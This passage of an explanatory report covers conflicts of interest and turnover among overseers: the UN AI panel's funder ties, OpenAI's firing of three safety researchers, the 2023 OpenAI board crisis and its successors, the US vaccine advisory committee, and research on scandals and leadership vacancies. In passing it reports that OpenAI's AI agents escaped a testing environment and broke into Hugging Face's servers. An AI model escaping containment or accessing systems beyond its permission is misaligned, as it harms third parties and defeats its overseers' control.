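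Sacks gave up the White House role in March 2026. He had been a special government employee, a part-time category for people who expect to work no more than 130 days a year. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that he joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and stepped back from day-to-day involvement, and it mentions no finding against him. Insiders regarded Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, as continuing his work inside the White House. In October Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as his new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

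The move reduced Sacks's direct power but did not necessarily end the conflict of interest. By November, Trump had commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the council Sacks joined. If Sacks still has large AI investments, he would be wise not to work on the report.

### Donors and the UN panel

On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) presented the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI as the first "global, independent scientific assessment" of the technology. Less than three months later, as Ahmed reported, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest over the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

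After that concession, the argument was over how much the ties mattered rather than whether they existed. Ties like these are easy to acquire in AI research, because some donors have supported both the companies and their critics. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and was for years one of the largest funders of research on AI's dangers. An academic who took one of its grants has a link to a funder of OpenAI, but it would be strange to assume that the grant made them friendlier to the company. A researcher whose whole institute depends on a donor with a large stake in an AI company is in a more difficult position.

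Readers need details to tell such cases apart. Tucker and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press, point out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts. They also expected a first report to explain how the panel discloses and manages its members' interests.

Nobody outside the AI panel clearly has the job of judging its members' conflicts of interest. Oweke explains for the Council on Foreign Relations that the climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary, a meeting of all member states, which sets the rules on such conflicts. The AI panel writes its own procedures, so members with ties to donors may help decide which ties are acceptable.

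A plenary would have its own problems. Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues consider this a bigger threat to the panel's independence than its funding. Even if a plenary confined itself to the ethics rules, governments could use those rules against scientists whose conclusions they disliked, which is the problem that arose with Burns.

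It would also be inconsistent to remove members over grants while keeping those who work for large technology companies, since a salary is a much closer tie. The panel openly included such employees from the start. With 40 members, it can easily ask one not to work on a passage about a particular company, so removal seems unnecessary in most cases. The panel also has time to publish each member's funding before its first full report is due in 2027.

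### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 were part of the company's internal checks, though they were employees and did not sit on an oversight body. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

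OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a week later the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It did not publicly identify the information or who had received it.

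The researchers describe three quite different situations. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still writing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.

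Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning humans can follow their reasoning well enough to notice trouble. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on whether OpenAI's newest models were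 becoming harder to monitor.

According to later reports described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. People who care about security commonly use disappearing messages, which can also hide a leak. The deleted messages cannot be used as evidence for or against the researchers.

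OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Employers rarely publish evidence against former staff, partly for legal reasons, and describing a leaked secret in detail can spread it further. AI companies are also under pressure to guard their technology better. But OpenAI investigated the case, decided it and announced the result itself. It could have shown the evidence in confidence to someone outside the company, and a short statement from that person would have been more credible than several from its spokespeople.

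OpenAI had fired safety researchers before. In 2024, months after a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner later said publicly that the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had sent to the board about weak security.

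Dismissing five safety researchers in under three years is worrying, but it does not show that OpenAI holds them to a stricter standard. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break confidentiality rules. Settling the question would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information or used disappearing messages. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked for part of this information in a letter of 29 October. They wanted to know by 13 November what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

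Dismissal also looks severe for some of what the researchers describe. If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI could have just disconnected an inbox. It could have replaced Korbak as METR's contact. But a company with evidence of deliberate leaking will not want to keep the people responsible, so whether OpenAI overreacted depends on evidence it has not published.

The researchers' larger worry is that their colleagues will now be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. OpenAI's treatment of METR will be a fairly good test of this. On 12 September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. If METR gets that access and OpenAI writes clear rules for staff who work with it, the dismissals will look more like an ordinary, if harsh, dispute over confidentiality. If the access shrinks or never arrives, the suspicion that OpenAI wanted less scrutiny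 will be much harder to reject.

### The shortage of people without ties

Most of these disputes arise because many of the people able to assess advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it. The largest models are very expensive to develop and the companies keep many details secret, so the easiest way to learn how the models work is to take a job at one of the companies. People also move back and forth. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and then returned to OpenAI, where she had been an intern. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, one of the independent firms that test the companies' models.

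Suppose 100 people could run a government testing institute, and 80 of them have worked for one of four large AI companies, 20 at each. A rule excluding everyone who has worked for these companies would leave 20 candidates. Excluding only people from one disfavoured company would leave 80, but researchers at all four would have to guess which company will be out of favour in two years, and some would decide not to risk leaving a well-paid job. Requiring directors to recuse themselves from work involving a former employer would keep all 100 candidates, but a director from one of the four companies would have to stay out of roughly a quarter of the institute's work.

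Governments can recruit from outside industry, as the US did with Fall, who came from government science, and Raman, who came from a university. Such people may manage an institute very well and rely on their staff for technical knowledge, although those staff probably have industry ties. Academics have ties too, as the UN panel found.

Another possibility is to accept people with industry ties but limit their number. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while governments were still negotiating over the panel, proposed that each working group could include up to three experts with links to industry. Companies would otherwise give their views through a separate advisory council. The cap prevents a majority with industry ties, but it is less effective at limiting influence, because three people with direct experience of the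 largest models could easily dominate a group whose other members have none.

For a testing institute, it may be more practical to appoint a director and a deputy from different companies, so that each can handle matters where the other has a conflict of interest. That requires a permanent director, a deputy with real authority, and enough money to attract both, but CAISI currently has a $10 million budget and an acting head who has another full-time job.

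## Who fills the empty seats

The US testing institute CAISI had at least three actual or intended heads in 2026, but it published too little under any of them to show whether each was easier on AI companies than the last. OpenAI's board is a better test of the claim that friendlier people take over after a scandal, because a lawsuit has exposed the private messages in which executives discussed possible directors. The public record of how new members of a US vaccine committee voted is a rarer kind of evidence.

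### Signs of a friendlier successor

It is usually easy to find out who chose a successor, but that doesn't settle how strict the successor will be, since even a company that picks its own overseers might prefer someone strict after an embarrassment. Ties such as past jobs, grants and shares are harder to find. Published views are a better guide than ties, although people soften their opinions when they want a job. Votes are the best evidence, as long as the old and new members voted on much the same question.

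Chance alone will often produce a successor with industry ties. If 30% of the qualified candidates have such ties and three empty seats are filled at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the new members will have them.

Comparing departing overseers with their replacements also tends to exaggerate the change. Overseers who leave after a quarrel are often the strictest members of their group, so even a randomly chosen successor will probably be milder. For this reason alone, Axon's new ethics council could look lenient beside the nine people who resigned from the old board. It is fairer to compare successors with the members who stayed, or with the people the company appointed before the trouble started.

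### The case against Altman, and his answer

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three ran the company, Sam Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said in a statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples.

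Some examples came out in May 2026, when several of those involved testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its early funders. Toner said there had been no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She also said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

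Two of Altman's senior colleagues supported much of this. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Both have since founded AI companies, so they are not neutral, but they had seen far more of Altman at work than the outside directors had.

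Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, had defended him in 2024, saying they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also noted that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. The launch may well have seemed minor at the time, but that does not explain why nobody mentioned it to the board.

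### What the outside review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly supported each side.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman and that its statement had accurately described its reasons. But it found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

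That last finding is weaker than it sounds. A board can have good reason to replace a chief executive it does not trust, even if nothing obliges it to. Trust and safety are also hard to separate, since directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point at the trial. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer, whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

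The review was only partly independent. WilmerHale was an outside firm, but a committee of Taylor and Summers chose it, as OpenAI announced in December 2023. Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have stayed out would have made that agreement look like a mistake. The old board's process was worse, because it accused Altman, judged the accusation and removed him without showing anyone the evidence.

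The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors, because Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its charitable purpose. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Who picked the new directors

OODA Loop, citing Bloomberg, reports that before his dismissal Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board after she co-authored a paper that criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices.

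Two days after Altman's dismissal, the directors had agreed in principle to step down and were vetting candidates to succeed them, Fortune reported. Altman was asking for existing directors to be removed as a condition of his return. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, played a central role in the talks.

On 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two of his colleagues. The technology news site GeekWire published the names after the trial made them public. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI appointed four months later.

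By that evening, Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was clever but "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

Musk's lawyers treated the messages as proof of Microsoft's influence over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor and Summers have said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. These accounts can all be true. The old directors kept enough control to get a compromise, but Altman and OpenAI's largest investor had a say in who would oversee Altman, which is unusual after a dismissal for lack of candour.

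The compromise was real at first. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, and D'Angelo kept his seat though he had voted against Altman, as Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* noted. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, on the day OpenAI announced the results of the review.

| | Directors who left in November 2023 | Outside directors who joined by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Toner, McCauley, Sutskever | Taylor, Summers, Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
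| Background | AI policy, technology start-ups, AI research | Large companies, government, a major foundation |
| Known position on Altman | All three voted to dismiss him | Taylor and Summers backed him after the review |

### Whether the new board was friendlier

OpenAI's old board dismissed Sam Altman, but in March 2024 the new board unanimously concluded that he was the right leader for the company.

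But D'Angelo was on both boards. He voted to dismiss Altman in November and joined the unanimous decision to keep him in March. Sutskever changed his mind within days and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, because he feared that the company would otherwise be destroyed. More than 90% of the staff had threatened to quit. Both men changed their positions once they knew the consequences of the dismissal, so the old board might eventually have taken Altman back without any new members.

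The directors' past employment would not have predicted their votes well. Sutskever had the closest tie to OpenAI of the four directors who dismissed Altman, and at the trial he estimated that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He also wrote the most damaging memo. Simo had no such stake when she joined the board as head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, but in 2025 she left Instacart to run a large part of OpenAI's business. Her move does not prove that she had been a lenient director, but it is reasonable to ask how strictly directors can oversee a chief executive who might later offer them a job.

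The new board differed most clearly in expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. When one of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why he had suggested nobody with a safety background, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up". That was sensible for a large investor to want after that week in November, but OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control for a different purpose.

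Along with the review, OpenAI did announce a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. But in 2024 it also broke up two teams that worked on long-term AI risks, including Campbell's. The old directors might not have prevented that either, but they would probably have asked more questions about it.

Toner and McCauley still defended the dismissal in The Economist in 2024, Business Insider reported. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, argues that the new directors are pressing the company harder for investor returns and that there is little chance of another dramatic firing.

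### Bankers, and then a critic

Two appointments in July 2026 fit Olson's description. David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with a possible stock market debut in 2027.

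*OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) reports that Vélez was a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia before he founded Nubank in 2013. Sequoia was among the investors that pushed for Altman's return, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, but Vélez had left the firm a decade before the crisis. The bankers' experience is a better guide to what they will contribute than this past connection. They know how to run large regulated companies and raise money, and neither is known for work on AI safety.

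In September the nonprofit's board added the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model could threaten the people who built it. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop one of its main training methods. When he joined the board, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that he would also sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on releasing new models.

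As a former employee, he has a closer tie to OpenAI than Toner or McCauley had, but judging by his stated views, he is one of the most worried people ever to sit on its board. His appointment is good evidence that OpenAI does not now admit only friendly directors. It came after a different kind of scandal, a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents like the one at Hugging Face, which gave the company a reason to appoint a credible critic to reassure people about safety.

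The new director has one vote on a board that had eight members before the summer's appointments, though his vote will count for more on the smaller safety committee. The public could judge OpenAI's oversight better from a list of the releases that committee has delayed or refused than from its members' careers. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, had not commented publicly on the agents' break-ins when the new director joined.

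### Larry Summers's seat

Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board to help steady the company, then became embroiled in a scandal himself. He resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Epstein died in 2019, so the correspondence predated Summers's appointment by at least four years, and nobody has suggested that it concerned OpenAI.

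Summers's resignation seems to have had little effect on safety oversight. He did not sit on the Safety and Security Committee, and the board was large enough to carry on without him. At Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, one resignation removed a quarter of the members.

No one directly replaced Summers on OpenAI's board. GeekWire listed eight directors in May 2026, all of whom had joined before he left. Vélez and Vince joined eight months after he resigned, and OpenAI presented neither as his successor. It would therefore be a stretch to say that this scandal brought anyone onto the board, friendly or otherwise.

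Its effect on credibility could be larger, because of the WilmerHale review. OpenAI had published only a summary, so the public had to trust the two people who oversaw the review and decided what to conclude from it. One of them then left in disgrace over his judgement in a different matter. The letters do not make WilmerHale's findings any less accurate, but people who had seen only the summary had less reason to ignore his disgrace than readers of the full report would have had.

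### Seventeen vaccine advisers

OpenAI does not publish its directors' votes, so the comparison with the old board depends mostly on one question, whether to keep Altman. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, votes in public. Its recommendations affect what insurers pay for.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He said that because of persistent conflicts of interest, replacing every member was necessary to restore public confidence. Two days later he named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting.

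Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California and her colleagues examined committee members' disclosures in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025. The share of members reporting a conflict of interest fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17.

Disclosures can miss conflicts. In 2009 a government inspector found at least one omission in 97% of the 2007 forms from the CDC's outside advisers, though these came from all of its advisory committees. Even if conflicts in 2024 were several times as common as members reported, most of the 17 would have had none. Kennedy could have removed those with conflicts or kept them out of particular votes. He also did not treat every tie to vaccine disputes as disqualifying, since at least two of his first appointees had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck.

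The new members soon began to change the committee's advice.

| Meeting | What the new members recommended | Vote | Earlier advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Only flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal | 5–1, one abstention | No preference |
| September 2025 | No combined measures-and-chickenpox vaccine (MMRV) for children under four | 8–3, one abstention | Separate injections preferred for the first dose, but parents could choose the combined one |
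| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination at birth as an individual decision if the mother tests negative | 8–3 | Vaccination of all healthy newborns |

The hepatitis B vote is the most informative of these because it reversed long-standing advice on a vaccine given to millions of babies. The September vote changed less than it might seem, because the committee already preferred separate injections for most young children.

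The new members did not vote as a bloc. In June they recommended a new antibody to protect babies from a respiratory virus by 5 votes to 2, and in September they split 6–6 on whether states should require a prescription for Covid vaccines, so that proposal failed. The table also makes their opinions look further from the old committee's than they were, because it lists questions that the new leadership chose to reopen and leaves out the many recommendations that nobody put to a vote. Still, the 17 dismissed members seem very unlikely to have approved the hepatitis B change.

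These votes support a version of the claim that replacements are friendlier, but the new members were friendlier to Kennedy, the minister they advised and a longtime campaigner against vaccines, not to vaccine makers. The old committee had a few industry ties, so someone who counted only those ties might have called the new one more independent.

### What the courts did

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, arguing that the changes to the committee and the vaccine schedule broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies must make decisions. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, issued a preliminary order, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported. It blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving and halted changes to the schedule until the court could decide the whole case.

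Turley (2026), in *Murphy's Law*, criticised the ruling and noted that the Supreme Court had already rebuked Murphy twice over immigration cases. Those rebukes are a reason to expect a serious appeal, but they do not show that Murphy was wrong about vaccines. The appeal judges also had doubts when they heard the case on 6 October. One said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

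The government's lawyer told the appeals judges that the committee could not meet, because a court might block any new appointees as well. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) quotes him asking the judges to let Kennedy "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work". The lawyer had an interest in stressing the disruption, which the government could have avoided by keeping more of the old members. But the lawsuit had kept the contested appointees out without bringing their predecessors back, and nearly seven months after Murphy's order, the country had no working committee to advise on new vaccines.

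### How much of this applies to AI

The vaccine committee shows how quickly an advisory body can change direction when one official can dismiss and replace all its members. The new members voted on thimerosal less than three weeks after the dismissals. Many AI advisory bodies are just as vulnerable, including every panel whose members a company appoints. The UN's scientific panel would be much harder to redirect because the General Assembly appoints its 40 members.

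Kennedy's dismissal of all 17 members was closer to a political removal than to a personnel scandal, since he made no individual case against any of them. It is therefore weak evidence of what happens after one overseer misbehaves and leaves. In the Summers case, which is more relevant, the seat stayed empty for a while.

Kennedy was hostile to much of the industry his committee dealt with, so members who were closer to him were less friendly to vaccine makers. But a government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly could appoint people who are friendlier to both the government and the companies, and it would then be hard to tell whose influence had decided the matter.

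Courts are less likely to intervene in disputes over who sits on a company's board. Doctors' groups could challenge Kennedy because he had to follow the rules that govern public agencies. Musk asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman from OpenAI's board and lost, even though he had helped found the company and could afford a three-week trial.

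## What research finds about trust and performance

AI oversight bodies are too few and too new for anyone to estimate how much a scandal usually harms them. Political scandals, vacancies in US government agencies and departures from company boards are much more common, so researchers can compare many cases.

### Whether the damage stays with the person

Von Sikorski (2018), in *The Aftermath of Political Scandals*, reviewed 78 studies with more than 54,000 participants. People generally thought less of a politician after a scandal. The size of the drop is much harder to estimate because most of the studies did not report results in a form he could average. The samples were also narrow, since about 69% of the studies used students and 65 of the 78 came from North America or Europe.

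Praino and Stockemer similarly found in *The Electoral Consequences of Scandals* that politicians involved in scandals get fewer votes and are less likely to be re-elected. They call their review a meta-analysis, which normally means combining many studies into one estimate, but a critic objects in the blog post *Political scandals and meta-analyses* that they only counted how many results pointed each way.

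Counting how many studies find an effect can be badly misleading. If every scandal lost a politician 3% of the vote, but the typical study was so small that it had only a 40% chance of detecting that loss, then on average six studies in ten would find no clear effect. Someone who counted them would conclude that scandals usually do no harm.

Individual studies give a rough idea of how much support politicians lose after a scandal. Peters and Welch, as described by von Sikorski, found that US politicians accused of corruption lost 6% to 11% of their expected vote, though most still won. Costas-Pérez and colleagues found losses of up to 14% when a politician faced corruption charges and the media covered the case heavily, but no loss when coverage was light or the courts took no further action. Few people could name an AI regulator, so most scandals in AI oversight are probably closer to the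 lightly covered cases, although the companies under oversight will still hear about them.

An oversight body can survive distrust of one former member, but distrust of everyone who works there is a greater threat. Some researchers expect scandals to spread distrust in this way, because each one reminds people that those in power misbehave. Others expect exposure to reassure the public. Von Sikorski cites Kumlin and Esaiasson, who argue that scandals may even make citizens more satisfied with democracy if the media and responsible politicians make sure that wrongdoers are "exposed and dealt with". They also suggest that people may be so used to scandals that one more changes nothing.

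In *The impact of political scandals on political support*, Maier (2010) tested competing theories by experiment because he considered the effect of scandals unclear. Support for parties, politicians and democracy had fallen in Western countries for decades, and one explanation was that scandals had become more common. But both trends could have a common cause, such as a more aggressive press. Experimenters can rule this out by showing a scandal to some people and not to others.

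Experiments have the opposite weakness, since reading about a scandal in a laboratory is not much like living through one. For *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (2020), von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes happened to be surveying Austrian voters when a major scandal broke near the end of the 2017 election campaign, so they could compare the same 559 people's answers before and just after it.

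The scandal did the most damage among the candidate's own supporters. Supporters who knew a lot about it also came to trust other politicians less, and this could happen even if they did not think worse of the candidate. If overseers are similar, a popular regulator's admirers might keep defending the regulator while losing some faith in everyone else in the field. But the study covered only one scandal in one country, and other events in the last weeks of the campaign could also have affected the results. It also provides little evidence about whether the distrust lasted.

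The Austrian study drew on a psychological theory, the inclusion/exclusion model, which holds that people judge a group partly by the members who come to mind. If a disgraced member seems typical, opinion of the whole group falls, but if people see that member as an exception, the others can look better by comparison. On this theory, the old UK regulator was vulnerable because the office legally consisted of one person, John Edwards. A board makes it easier to treat one member as an exception, unless all its members come under investigation together, as Italy's did.

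### Which scandals do more harm

*Are Financial or Moral Scandals Worse?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2011) describes an experiment within a national US survey. People reacted more harshly to financial scandals than to moral ones when neither involved an abuse of power, and abuse of power substantially affected their reactions to both. People are therefore unlikely to see an overseer's bullying of staff as a private failing, since it depends on the overseer's authority over them.

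Hypocrisy also makes a scandal worse. In two of the studies von Sikorski reviewed, people judged an unfaithful politician more harshly if he had campaigned on moral values. This should worry regulators, whose job is to hold others to a standard. A request for staff emails would embarrass most public bodies, but it looks much worse at a privacy authority.

The accuser's identity matters too. Winters and Weitz-Shapiro found that accusations from a federal audit did more damage to a politician than the same kind of accusation from the opposition party. This suggests that people give a finding more weight when its source has less to gain. An independent investigation is therefore likely to be harder on a guilty overseer than a political attack would be, though this doesn't prove that it protects the institution.

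Dancey surveyed the same Americans twice and found that those who were already cynical about politicians were more likely to read ambiguous information as evidence of guilt. Conflicts of interest are often ambiguous. A vague admission, like the UN's about its AI panel, lets both cynics and admirers assume whatever details fit their existing views.

### Whether punishment restores trust

The political evidence on how to recover is thin and partly contradictory. Camerlo and Pérez-Liñán studied 12 Latin American countries and concluded that presidents may improve their chances of re-election by removing ministers early in the term, while there is still time to repair the government's image. The ministry itself does not necessarily benefit.

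Resigning or apologising is not always the best choice for the accused. In an experiment by Chanley and colleagues, described by von Sikorski, people preferred politicians who explained their actions by appealing to ethical principles over those who denied everything. But Johnson found that denying the charge and attacking the accusers could lead to better ratings. If Johnson is right, an overseer's interest in contesting the charge may conflict with the institution's interest in ending the scandal quickly.

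Accounting researchers have a better measure of lost trust, called the earnings response coefficient. When a company reports higher or lower profits than investors expected, its share price usually moves. The coefficient measures how much the price moves relative to the size of the surprise, and it falls if investors stop believing the company's figures. A profit surprise that once moved the share price by 5% might then move it by only 2%.

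This often happens after a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reported on a study of 1,208 restatements that public companies announced between January 1997 and June 2006. The coefficient was no longer depressed after the fourth or fifth quarter at companies that dismissed both the chief executive and the finance chief within a year, or that replaced the audit committee chair or the external auditor.

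Punishment seems to help, but investors may still need about a year to trust the company again. The companies also chose whether to replace anyone, so those that did may have been more honest or better run in other ways.

*Governance and performance changes after accusations of corporate fraud* covers US companies that faced charges of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001. The accused companies later added outside directors, and their long-run performance was similar to that of companies that were not accused. The paper's explanation is that improved controls helped repair reputations. That may be right, but performance would look the same if the accusations had never done lasting harm. Comparing accused companies that reformed with those that did not would be more informative.

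The companies in such studies often had weak oversight to begin with. Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, examined 87 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before detection, these firms had fewer outside directors and fewer audit committee meetings than comparable firms, so some of the improvement after a scandal may only bring them level with those firms.

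The evidence is better on rules that apply to everyone. After the accounting scandals around 2000, Congress and the US stock exchanges required companies to have more independent boards and audit committees, and banned auditors from selling their clients most other services. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* compares companies that had to change with those that already complied. This comparison largely avoids the problem of companies choosing their own reforms.

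The required increase in board independence significantly reduced fraud. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, and the ban on other services did not reduce fraud. This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that scandals can produce rules that work, though the same wave of scandals also produced the ineffective ban.

### What an empty top post does to an agency

At any time, at least 30% of the leadership jobs in US Cabinet departments have no Senate-confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). Acting officials usually do these jobs in the meantime, so researchers who study vacancies mostly compare temporary heads with permanent ones.

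Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, used a 2020 survey in which senior federal officials rated their own agency from 1 to 5. They compared the average rating for each of 77 agencies with the number of months it had lacked a confirmed head since President Trump took office in January 2017. On average, agencies had lacked one for 17 of about 42 months.

Officials may not be the best judges of their own agency, so *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) uses ratings from officials elsewhere in government, mostly people who had worked with the agency. The 4,555 ratings were enough to score 142 agencies.

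The table gives the estimated fall in an agency's rating in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the agencies' ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average agency among 100 would drop from the middle to about 31st from the bottom after a fall of half a standard deviation, and to about 16th after a fall of a full one.

| Time without a confirmed head | Officials rating their own agency (Piper and Lewis) | Officials rating other agencies (Richardson and colleagues) |
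|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 24 months | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| About 42 months | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Piper and Lewis report in their summary a fall of about one standard deviation after three to four years, which is the top of their range. The two studies agree well but are not independent, because they use the same survey and the same administration's vacancies. Only 9.1% of the invited officials completed the survey. The studies' agreement still makes it less likely that staff were just blaming their agency's problems on the lack of a boss, since outsiders saw much the same thing.

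Richardson and colleagues also found that the damage comes early. Their formula for all agencies implies a fall of about 0.29 points in the first year, 0.18 in the second and 0.06 in the third, on a scale from roughly −2 to 1.4. They suggest that staff and outsiders eventually treat the acting head as permanent. If this pattern is real, even a six-month vacancy could do noticeable harm. But the study compared different agencies at one moment and did not track any agency over time.

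### Why temporary heads avoid hard problems

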